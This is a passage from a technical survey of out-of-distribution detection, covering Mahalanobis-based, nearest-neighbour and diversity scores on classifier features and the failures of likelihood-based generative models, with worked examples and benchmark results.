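Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Every class k has its own mean μ_k, the average feature vector of its training pictures. All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features scatter around their class mean in each direction. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

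M(x) = −min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The factor Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation relative to the usual scatter in that direction. In the toy network, the third feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, so B's value of 3 lies six standard deviations from the mean and adds 36 to the squared distance. If a threshold of about 7.8 accepts 95% of ID inputs, the five test inputs fare as follows:

| Input | Squared distance | Distance | MSP | Log-sum-exp |
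|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an ordinary cat | 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| B, odd only in the ignored feature | 36 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| C, between the two classes | 5.78 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| D, a cat and a dog together | 16 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| E, weakly activated | 18 | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The distance doesn't flag C, but MSP does. C is 1.7 standard deviations from the cat mean in each of two directions, and many ordinary cats are just as far from the mean. MSP flags C because those deviations happen to point towards the dogs.

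Here the two scores complement each other even at a fixed false-alarm rate. If each may reject only 2.5% of ID inputs, the distance threshold rises to about 9.3 and the MSP threshold drops to about 0.77. The pair then rejects at most 5% of ID inputs and still catches B, C, D and E, while the distance alone catches three of them. These inputs are artificial, so the example shows only that such a gain is possible.

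### The link to softmax

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model with Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical method that fits a Gaussian to each class and then uses Bayes's rule to obtain class probabilities. Expanding the squared distance gives

(z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k

The first term on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes's rule. The remaining terms are linear in z. The result is a softmax classifier whose weights for class k are Σ⁻¹μ_k and whose constant is −½μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k plus the logarithm of the class's frequency.

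Gaussian features with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" such Gaussians, but many other feature distributions lead to the same softmax probabilities. They support the inference by showing that assigning each picture to the nearest class mean is about as accurate as using the network's own head. That test can't confirm the assumption that matters for OOD detection, because classification depends only on the differences between the distances, from which zᵀΣ⁻¹z drops out, while the OOD score depends on the distance itself.

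The energy score omits the same term, so it need not follow the density of the data. Under the Gaussian model, the log density of the features z is LSE − ½zᵀΣ⁻¹z plus a constant, where LSE is the log-sum-exp of the logits that the model implies. The Mahalanobis score includes the quadratic term, which corrects the omission if the features really are Gaussian.

### Layers, pixel shifts and the data used to tune them

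In the method that beat ODIN, Lee and colleagues also computed a separate distance at several layers of the network, because the earlier layers often separated ID from OOD inputs better than the last. At each layer they applied ODIN's pixel shift, but chose it to raise that layer's score. The final score was a weighted sum of the layers' scores, with weights from a logistic regression trained to tell ID from OOD examples.

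For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD inputs, they reported these results in percent:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9 | 67.5 |
| ODIN | 96.7 | 13.5 |
| Distance at the last hidden layer | 93.9 | 45.5 |
| Distance with the pixel shift | 98.3 | 7.7 |
| Distance with several layers | 98.4 | 8.6 |
| Distance with both | 99.1 | 3.6 |

The plain distance was better than MSP but clearly worse than ODIN, so the method needed the two additions to beat ODIN. Lee and colleagues tuned these on 1,000 images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets. They also tried tuning on adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool the network) instead of OOD images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, this reduced the method's AUROC on house numbers from 98.4% to 84.4%. ODIN tuned the same way reached 72.0%, and MSP, which needs no tuning, reached 79.5%.

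Tuning on OOD data that differs from the test data can do more harm. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tuned the full method on images of house numbers and tested it on LSUN, a collection of scenes. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the AUROC was 43.4%, worse than guessing, compared with 98.2% after tuning on LSUN. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the same change of tuning set lowered the AUROC by less than one point. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, note that the field has since moved to using only the last hidden layer, which leaves no layer weights to tune.

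### Which directions do the work

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted that all classes share one covariance. A softmax head compares features with class weights by inner products, so training tends to spread each class outwards along its own ray from the origin. Classes that stretch in different directions cannot have the same covariance. Kamoi and Kobayashi therefore looked for another explanation for how well the Mahalanobis distance works.

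The squared distance splits into one term for each principal direction of the covariance:

distance² = Σ_i y_i² / λ_i

where y_i is the deviation along direction i and λ_i is the variance of the training features in that direction. A small deviation in a direction with little variance can add as much as a large one elsewhere. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, which has 512 features, the nine directions with the most variance reached an AUROC of 88.1% on house numbers. The other 503 reached 94.1%, slightly more than the 93.9% of all directions together.

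Class information was unnecessary too. Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted a single Gaussian to all the training features, and the distance from the overall mean also gave 93.9%, with or without the first nine principal directions. Simple classifiers they trained on those nine directions reached 94.1% accuracy, while the remaining 503 gave only 20.5%. On this test, the distance therefore depended mostly on information that contributes little to classification. *ViM* later based a hybrid score on a similar observation.

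If that is right, the distance and a softmax score should work better together, so Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the logistic regression. They tuned everything on house numbers and tested on LSUN. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, ODIN alone had an AUROC of 81.1%, the class-free distance 88.1%, and the two together 96.9%. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the distance alone reached 76.7%, but adding ODIN reduced it to 56.4%. ODIN alone was close to chance on that network, and the weights learned on house numbers did not work well for LSUN.

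### Relative Mahalanobis distance

House numbers look nothing like the CIFAR-10 classes. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied a harder case, a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and found almost the opposite pattern. OOD inputs had clearly larger deviations in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions, ID and OOD inputs deviated about equally, but there were so many of these directions that their summed deviations obscured the difference in the first 120.

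Their remedy is to subtract the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, with mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0:

RMD(x) = −min_k [(z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k) − (z − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (z − μ_0)]

Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this is a log likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the features fit the nearest class's Gaussian than the Gaussian for the training data as a whole. In directions that do not separate the classes, the two Gaussians nearly coincide and their terms cancel. Ren and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which only one of many dimensions distinguished ID from OOD. The ordinary distance reached an AUROC of 83.1%, and the relative distance separated the two groups perfectly.

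On real data, with networks trained from scratch, the relative distance beat the ordinary one in all three tests. The AUROCs in percent were:

| Training data and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Genomic sequences | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |

The ordinary distance was also unstable during training. On the genomic sequences, its AUROC peaked early at 66.2% and then fell to 53.1%, even though the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy. It did not help with a vision transformer pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary distance reached 94.4% and the relative one 93.1%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning makes most of the features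 useful for separating classes, so there is little to subtract from the ordinary distance.

The toy network shows a drawback of the subtraction. A, B and E all get a relative distance of about −0.9, so the score accepts B and E as readily as the ordinary cat. C gets 5.8 and D gets 8.0, both above the 95% threshold of about 2.8. Relative Mahalanobis therefore detects and misses the same inputs as MSP.

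In general, with K classes, the subtraction leaves at most K − 1 directions, the ones that separate the class means once Σ⁻¹ has rescaled the features. If the head is the one that Gaussian discriminant analysis implies, the differences between its logits measure the features along exactly these directions, and the relative distance depends only on those differences. A trained head may not match this one, but the closer it comes, the more relative Mahalanobis behaves like a logit-based score and the less information it can add to such a score. The small differences between the last two columns above are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

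Müller and Hein's results are consistent with a trade-off between near and far OOD inputs. With an ImageNet ResNet-152, the relative distance cut the FPR95 from 64.9% to 52.7% on NINCO, a near-OOD set whose makers removed pictures of known classes. But it raised the average FPR95 from 44.4% to 51.8% over five OOD sets that also include textures and other less similar pictures. The pattern was the same for their ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

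*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) addresses near-OOD inputs by adjusting the covariance instead of using subtraction. On a ResNet-18, this raised the average AUROC over four near-OOD comparisons from 68.8% to 79.8%, and the same adjustment also improved the relative distance.

### Nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, did not model the features as Gaussian. They first ran a normality test, which rejected the Gaussian model for the features of each class at the 5% level. With thousands of images, such a test can reject normality because of a harmless deviation, so the comparison of detection results matters more.

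Their score requires the stored features of the training pictures. It divides every feature vector by its length, finds the k-th closest training picture, and takes minus the distance to it:

KNN(x) = −‖z/‖z‖ − z_(k)‖

where z_(k) is the k-th closest of the stored unit vectors. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. An input scores high if at least k training pictures point in nearly the same direction, whatever shape the class has. Sun and colleagues found that the normalisation was essential, and that simply using the raw features of a standard classifier did not work well.

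On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had the lowest average FPR95, but the individual datasets (all in percent) show a different picture:

| OOD inputs | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 54.4 | 9.2 | 28.0 |
| LSUN scenes | 10.2 | 67.7 | 18.5 |
| iSUN scenes | 27.5 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Textures | 55.2 | 23.2 | 26.7 |
| Places365 scenes | 42.8 | 83.5 | 47.8 |
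| Average | 38.0 | 37.9 | 29.2 |

Nearest neighbours wasn't the best on any of the five datasets. Mahalanobis was best on three and energy on two, but each failed badly on at least one. Energy and Mahalanobis have almost the same average but opposite strengths, so they are natural candidates for a combination. The table alone can't show how much combining them would improve detection at the same false-alarm rate.

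The training loss also affects how well these scores work. Sun and colleagues trained another network with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls pictures of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. On that network, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 11.1%, against 16.5% for a Mahalanobis score. On ImageNet with contrastive training, the gap between the two scores was about 25 percentage points.

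### Why the length of the features matters

Müller and Hein kept the Gaussian model but asked why it works well on some networks and poorly on others. For example, SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO with the Mahalanobis score. A vision transformer with only 84.5% accuracy, trained with augreg, a recipe of augmentation and regularisation, had an FPR95 of 31.3%.

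The difference lies in the feature norm, the length of the vector z. In many dimensions, a Gaussian produces vectors of nearly constant length. For example, if each of 1,024 features is an independent standard Gaussian, the length averages about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. SwinV2-B also has 1,024 features, but the length of its feature vector varies far more than it would under the fitted Gaussians, both within a class and between classes.

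This violates the model's assumptions in two ways. If the features of one class differ mainly in length, they lie along a ray, with far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. If one class has longer features than another, its features usually also vary more, so the shared covariance is too narrow for the first class and too wide for the second. Müller and Hein measured how far the variances of individual classes deviate from the shared one. Their measure, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg transformer.

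As a result, the distance partly measures the length of the feature vector. On SwinV2-B, inputs with long feature vectors had large distances and inputs with short ones had small distances, whether they were ID or OOD. Each direction contributes 1 on average to a training picture's squared distance from its own class mean, so 1,024 features give an average of 1,024. Much of this total can come from small deviations in many unimportant directions, and these shrink when the whole vector shrinks. An input with a very short feature vector can therefore lie closer to a class mean than a typical training picture. Plain black or single-colour images tend to produce such vectors. The Mahalanobis score on SwinV2-B failed ten of 17 simple noise and colour tests, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images in each of those ten.

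Mahalanobis++ addresses this by dividing every feature vector by its length, both when fitting the means and covariance and when scoring. On SwinV2-B, this lowered the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the detector passed all 17 simple tests. The mismatch between class variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The rejected ID images came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634, so they were less concentrated in a few badly fitted classes.

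Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped on 41 of the models. Two of the three exceptions were augreg transformers, whose feature lengths already behaved much as the Gaussian model predicts. The third was a ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. The nearest-neighbour score also uses normalised features, but it did worse than Mahalanobis++ on all 44 models. The covariance is therefore still useful once the features have equal length, despite the objection to Gaussian assumptions.

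*CORE* found a much larger benefit on an ImageNet ResNet-50, where normalisation raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 63.6% to 82.5%. Without normalisation, the score was far weaker there than in Müller and Hein's test, with an FPR95 of 83.6% compared with 49.5%. The two studies used different OOD sets, and *CORE* fitted the Gaussians to only 1% of the training pictures, about 13 per class. The two networks share a name but may also have different weights. Normalisation improved the AUROC on all five networks in *CORE*, by 1.4 points on Swin to 18.9 on this ResNet.

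Removing the length also removes information. Suppose the toy network receives a sixth input, a very faint cat with features (1, 0, 0). Its squared distance from the cat mean is 9, so the ordinary distance rejects it. After normalisation it is identical to the ordinary cat A, so no score based on normalised features can tell them apart. Log-sum-exp gives it 1.31 and rejects it. Normalised distances and energy may therefore combine well where OOD inputs have short features, but Müller and Hein found that OOD features can be longer than ID features in some pretrained networks.

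### How much reference data a distance needs

All these scores depend on a set of reference pictures, but some need far more than others. *CORE* varied the share of ImageNet training pictures available to each score and measured the AUROC over eight OOD datasets, in percent:

| Score and network | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, ResNet-50 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| Nearest neighbours, ViT | 44.8 | 37.0 | 77.8 |
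| Nearest neighbours, Swin | 83.6 | 71.4 | 85.9 |
| Mahalanobis++, ResNet-50 | 82.5 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Mahalanobis++, ViT | 84.1 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Mahalanobis++, Swin | 89.3 | 90.1 | 90.2 |

Mahalanobis++ lost at most 1.4 points when the reference set shrank to 1%. Nearest neighbours lost 33 points on ViT and fell below chance, so OOD inputs usually lay closer to their k-th neighbour than ID inputs did. One reason is that Mahalanobis++ pools the images of all classes to estimate a single covariance, whereas the distance to a neighbour depends on which individual images are in the set.

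*CORE* attributes the failure to hubness, a tendency in high-dimensional data for a few points to become the nearest neighbours of many others. The squared distance between two points equals the sum of their squared distances from the centre of the data, minus twice the inner product of their offsets from that centre. In many dimensions, that inner product is usually small for unrelated points. A training picture near the centre is therefore relatively close to almost everything, including OOD inputs. If an OOD input also lies near the centre, it can have closer neighbours than an ordinary picture from the edge of a known class.

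Hubness could explain why OOD inputs look familiar, but it doesn't by itself explain why the AUROC falls as the reference set grows from 1% to 10% of the training set and then recovers. The choice of k may contribute. With 13 reference pictures per class, the fifty nearest neighbours of any picture must include other classes, so the score no longer measures how well an input fits its own class. But with 128 per class, all fifty neighbours can come from the same class, and ViT and Swin still did worse. A value of k that suits the full training set may not suit a smaller one, and anyone who uses nearest neighbours with few reference pictures would have to check this on their own network.

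### Novelty as an increase in diversity

A recent alternative uses the Vendi Score, a measure of diversity that counts the effective number of different items in a collection. In the version used here, two identical feature vectors count as 1 and two perpendicular ones as 2. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add the test input's features to the training features of a class and measure how much the diversity of the class rises. A large rise means the input is unlike the class, so their score needs a minus sign to match this report's convention.

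With normalised features, the test input affects the diversity only through its average squared cosine similarity to the training images of the class. Pasarkar and Dieng simplify further by keeping only the main direction u_c of each class, so the input contributes only its squared cosine with that direction, (u_cᵀz)²/‖z‖². In practice, the score measures an angle to each class, and in this respect it is similar to the distance-based methods.

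It then weights the classes by the network's softmax probabilities, which makes it a hybrid score in this report's terms. An optional last step subtracts the input's novelty relative to the whole training set, much as Ren and colleagues subtract a class-free distance. Pasarkar and Dieng choose the settings using ID images and images of Gaussian noise. They report strong results on ResNets and transformers, and report that the score performs as well with 1% of the training data. The lower data requirement is plausible because one direction per class is much easier to estimate than a full covariance.

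### Memory and compute

Take a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 2,048 features, 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training pictures. At four bytes per number, the methods require roughly the following in addition to the network's forward pass:

| Method | What it stores | Memory | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | Class means and one covariance | 25 MB | 6 million |
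| Relative Mahalanobis | The same and a second covariance | 42 MB | 10 million |
| Nearest neighbours, full search | Features of every training picture | 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of the data | Features of 12,800 pictures | 105 MB | 26 million |
| Vendi Novelty Score | One direction per class | 8 MB | 2 million |

The figures for Mahalanobis assume an efficient implementation that rescales the features once and then compares them with rescaled class means. Pasarkar and Dieng give the number of operations as proportional to the number of classes times the square of the number of features, which would be about 4 billion multiplications here, but that assumes Σ⁻¹ is applied separately for every class. The efficient implementation gives the same distances with a small fraction of the computation.

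Approximate search makes nearest neighbours faster than the table suggests. Sun and colleagues say that modern software can search billions of stored images in milliseconds, but the method still needs memory to hold data from every training image. They also point out that inverting a covariance matrix, which nearest neighbours avoids, can be numerically unstable. The original method of Lee and colleagues is slower than the plain distance because its pixel shift needs a gradient and another run through the network for each layer it uses.

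## From 2018: scores from likelihood and reconstruction

All the distances described so far depend on a classifier's features, which may omit any information that doesn't help separate the classes. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) describes the extreme case of a network that solves its task using only the first pixel, and so is confident about any picture whose first pixel looks right. A generative model avoids this problem in principle, because it learns p(x), the distribution of the pictures themselves, and so has to account for every pixel. It also needs no class labels. The natural OOD score is the log-likelihood, log p(x), which is the log density that the model assigns to an input.

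Christopher Bishop proposed this kind of novelty detection in 1994, and the idea remained popular. In 2018, two groups found that deep generative models can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar pictures than to their training pictures.

### Higher likelihood for unseen data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, mainly studied Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network f that turns a picture into a vector of the same size. Its density follows from the change-of-variables formula:

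log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here p_Z is a fixed distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The second term, called the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Researchers often convert the result to bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean a higher likelihood.

| Training data for Glow | Test pictures | Bits per dimension |
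|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.39 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the per-value gap between the last two rows adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore typically assigns an image of a house number a density about 2^3300 times that of a CIFAR-10 image.

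Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with celebrity faces as training data and house numbers as OOD inputs. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave a higher likelihood to house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet. The effect also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, and in variational autoencoders, which generate a picture from a short code. Stopping Glow's training early would not have prevented it, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glows made almost no difference. Choi and colleagues independently found that Glow gives house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10.

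Reversing the score does not solve the problem, because the effect goes in only one direction. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers, it did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood. A detector that rejected high likelihoods would therefore catch house numbers when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, but miss CIFAR-10 pictures when it was trained on house numbers.

### Why simple pictures score high

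Part of the explanation lies in the spread of the pixel values. Suppose a Gaussian model fits training data with variance σ² in each of D dimensions. Other inputs with the same mean but a smaller variance v then have an average log density that is higher by

D(σ² − v) / (2σ²)

If v is 20% below σ² and D is 3,072, the difference is 307, although no single value looks unusual. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar approximation for flows whose volume term is the same for every input. House numbers have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance in all three colour channels, so the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for them. They trained such a flow, and it did give house numbers the higher likelihood. They also confirmed that moving an image's pixels towards grey raises its likelihood. The derivation doesn't cover the ordinary Glow, where most of the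 gap came from the volume term.

Choi and colleagues point out more generally that a region of high density may contain almost no probability. A standard Gaussian with 784 dimensions is densest at the origin, where the log density is 392 higher than at a distance of 28. Yet nearly all samples lie at about that distance, because the region around the origin has so little volume. An input can therefore have a higher density than every training example and still be unlike all of them.

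This argument predicts that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 will place its training images about 55.4 from the origin. Choi and colleagues found that Glow placed CIFAR-10, house numbers and celebrity faces at average distances between 42 and 54. Even the CIFAR-10 images were closer to the origin than predicted, so geometry alone does not account for the result.

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argue that the failure occurs because the likelihood depends too much on how simple an image is and too little on whether it resembles the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues found that single-colour images, the simplest kind, had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

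Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain how this preference arises in flows built from coupling layers. Each coupling layer masks some of the values, computes two numbers s and t for each masked value from the unmasked ones, and applies

new value = (old value + t) · exp(s)

The layer adds the sum of all the s to the volume term, so a larger s increases the log density through that term. But a larger s also magnifies whatever remains after adding t, and values further from zero have lower density under the Gaussian. A large s therefore increases the total only if −t is a good prediction of the masked value. If the typical error is e, the best s is −log e, so reducing the error tenfold adds 2.3 to the log density for every masked value.

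Masked pixels are easy to predict when their neighbours are visible, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. This is as true of house numbers as of dogs, and plain backgrounds are the easiest to predict. Kirichenko and colleagues also masked whole halves of pictures, so that neighbouring pixels gave little help. A flow trained on clothing still reproduced the hidden halves of handwritten digits almost perfectly in its second and third layers. It could do so because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it. A network trained only on clothing could not have inferred one half of a digit from the other.

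Kirichenko and colleagues restricted both routes by adding a narrow bottleneck to the networks that compute s and t. The flow trained on clothing then gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. The bottleneck helped less for the flow trained on celebrity faces, which still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

The training objective cannot rule out this behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar pictures, another density has the same values on all training pictures but arbitrarily high values on the unfamiliar ones. Both densities fit the training data equally well, so the architecture and the training procedure determine which one the network learns. The energy score has a similar problem, since adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the score but not the loss.

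A flow can work much better when it is trained on features that describe an image's content instead of on raw pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The flows for house numbers and celebrity faces detected the other datasets with AUROCs close to 100%. The flow for CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 73%, whereas flows on raw pixels gave house numbers the highest likelihood regardless of which of the three datasets they were trained on. The likelihood from a flow on features is a feature-based score, similar to the Mahalanobis distance but more flexible.

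### Subtracting a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide an input into a background part and a semantic part. In pictures, the semantic part is the object. The background can dominate the likelihood. In a PixelCNN++ model of clothing, the log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels in the picture. Their method removes the background in four steps:

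1. Train a generative model p_θ on the training data.
2. Make perturbed copies of the data by replacing a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%, with other values. This destroys most of the structure of the objects but keeps the general statistics.
3. Train a second model p_θ₀, with the same architecture, on the perturbed copies.
4. Score each input by the log-likelihood ratio, LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x).

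An invented example shows how the background cancels. A picture of clothing has 400 background pixels and 384 pixels of fabric, while a digit has 650 background pixels and 134 pixels of ink. Both models give each background pixel a log probability of −0.1 and each ink pixel −3.5, but the main model gives each fabric pixel −3 and the background model gives it −3.5. The main model's log-likelihood is −1,192 for the clothing and −534 for the digit, so the digit wrongly appears more familiar. Subtracting the background model's log-likelihood gives a log ratio of 192 for the clothing and 0 for the digit, which reverses the order. Ren and colleagues observed the same pattern in their data, with ratios close to zero for digits and mostly positive for clothing.

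They also tested the method on short DNA sequences from bacteria. The ten known classes had been discovered before 2011, and the OOD test classes after 2016. These are the AUROCs in percent:

| Score | Clothing, with digits as OOD | Bacterial DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 8.9 | 62.6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 99.4 | 75.5 |
| WAIC, five generative models | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| MSP | 73.4 | 63.4 |
| ODIN (adapted for DNA) | 75.2 | 69.7 |
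| Mahalanobis distance | 94.2 | 52.5 |
| Classifier trained to recognise perturbed copies | 45.5 | 63.5 |

With CIFAR-10 as training data and house numbers as OOD inputs, the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 9.5% to 93.0%. Two years later, the relative Mahalanobis distance applied the same kind of subtraction to a classifier's features.

The classifier in the last row of the table, trained to separate the original data from the perturbed copies, did slightly worse than guessing on digits, while the two generative models were almost perfect. In theory, an ideal classifier of this kind would estimate the same ratio as the generative models, up to a constant. But training determines the ratio only where original or perturbed pictures occur, and digits are neither. How well the likelihood ratio works therefore depends on how the two models extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs, and the formula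 doesn't guarantee that they extrapolate well.

Ren and colleagues chose the perturbation rate using OOD validation data that differed from the test data. For the house-number test, they used greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, which earlier work had identified as difficult for generative models. The two sets show different subjects, but a rate that corrects the likelihood for one may well suit the other.

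Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity without training a second model. Their score uses an estimate of the input's complexity, which can come from an ordinary lossless image compressor. A compressor that stores a picture in L(x) bits corresponds to a model that gives the picture a probability of 2^−L(x), so the likelihood ratio in bits becomes

log₂ p(x) + L(x)

Glow needs about 10,640 bits to encode an average CIFAR-10 picture and 7,340 bits for a picture of a house number. If the compressor needed 14,000 and 8,000 bits (invented figures), subtracting Glow's bits would give scores of 3,360 and 660, and the CIFAR-10 picture would correctly rank as more familiar. The score has no parameters to tune, and Serrà and colleagues report that it matches or beats existing approaches across many datasets, models and complexity estimates.

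*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends this approach to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Training such a model maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, made up of contributions from different noise levels. Image complexity strongly affects the contributions from low noise levels, where only fine detail remains to be restored. A corrected likelihood ratio performed comparably to the best generative methods.

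Choi and colleagues instead look for disagreement between several models. They train five models from different random starting points and compute

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

where the mean and variance are taken over the five models. The name stands for Watanabe-Akaike information criterion. An input scores low if the models disagree about it. This rejected house numbers for models of CIFAR-10, which surprised Choi and colleagues, because in a simple Gaussian example WAIC is highest at the origin, just like the density. They found that the five Glows disagreed more about how far house numbers lie from the origin than about CIFAR-10. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, however, WAIC reached only 22.1% on digits. Choi and colleagues had used variational autoencoders for clothing, whereas Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++, so the benefit seems to depend on the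 type of model.

### Rejecting likelihoods that are too high

If familiar inputs cluster at moderate likelihoods, a detector should reject inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test whether inputs belong to the typical set, the region that contains nearly all of the model's probability. In its simplest form, the score for one input is

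T(x) = −|log p(x) − m|

where m is the average log-likelihood of the training data. For a batch, the batch's average log-likelihood replaces log p(x). The test works with any model whose likelihood can be computed or closely approximated, and it detected the OOD data in several of the difficult cases from 2018.

Batches help because averaging reduces random variation. Suppose the log-likelihoods of ID inputs have a standard deviation of 1 around m, and those of OOD inputs have the same spread around m + 1. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detects about 17% of single OOD inputs. In batches of 25, the standard deviation of the average drops to 0.2, and the test detects more than 99% of OOD batches.

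This gain requires every input in the batch to come from the same source. Kirichenko and colleagues consider that unrealistic for most applications, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs arrive mixed. They add that the test cannot detect OOD data whose likelihoods are distributed like those of the training data, however large the batch.

Morningstar and colleagues' density of states estimation computes several statistics of an input under a generative model and estimates how common similar values are in the training data. It can therefore detect an input that has an ordinary likelihood but an unusual value for another statistic.

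Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the result depends on which statistics the researchers choose. In the 784-dimensional Gaussian, the origin has a very unusual length, but the average of its coordinates is ordinary. The point whose coordinates are all 1 has a typical length of 28, but its average of 1 lies 28 standard deviations from the expected value of 0. Using both statistics catches both points, but any finite list of statistics will miss some way in which an input can be unusual.

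Lu and colleagues describe another criterion, which accepts an input only if the model gives it a high density and the region around it holds a non-negligible share of the probability. To assess the second condition, the criterion uses an estimate of the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which the model's images vary near that input. A sharp density peak with few such directions can contain very little probability, so the criterion can reject a simple image despite its high density.

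### What the best test would need

Le Lan and Dinh objected that even a perfect model's density scores depend on how the data are measured. Suppose the brightness x of a picture is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so every brightness has a density of 1. If we record x² for the same pictures instead, the density becomes 1/(2x), and dark pictures look the most familiar. If we record √x, the density becomes 2√x, and bright pictures look the most familiar.

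Density therefore has no absolute meaning as a measure of familiarity, but this can't explain all of the failures from 2018. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues trained assigns a probability to each discrete pixel value, and relabelling the values would not change these probabilities. The model still gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

Exact probabilities can also be a poor guide to whether an input is out of distribution. Li and colleagues give the example of a training set with a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If the set contains as many dogs as cats and all breeds of a species are equally common, each breed of dog is a hundred times rarer than each breed of cat. A model that learns this distribution exactly assigns every dog a lower likelihood than every cat, but this difference doesn't help detect images of anything else, such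 as furniture.

What a detector should estimate is the probability that an input is OOD. By Bayes's rule,

p(OOD | x) / p(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] · [p(OOD) / p(ID)]

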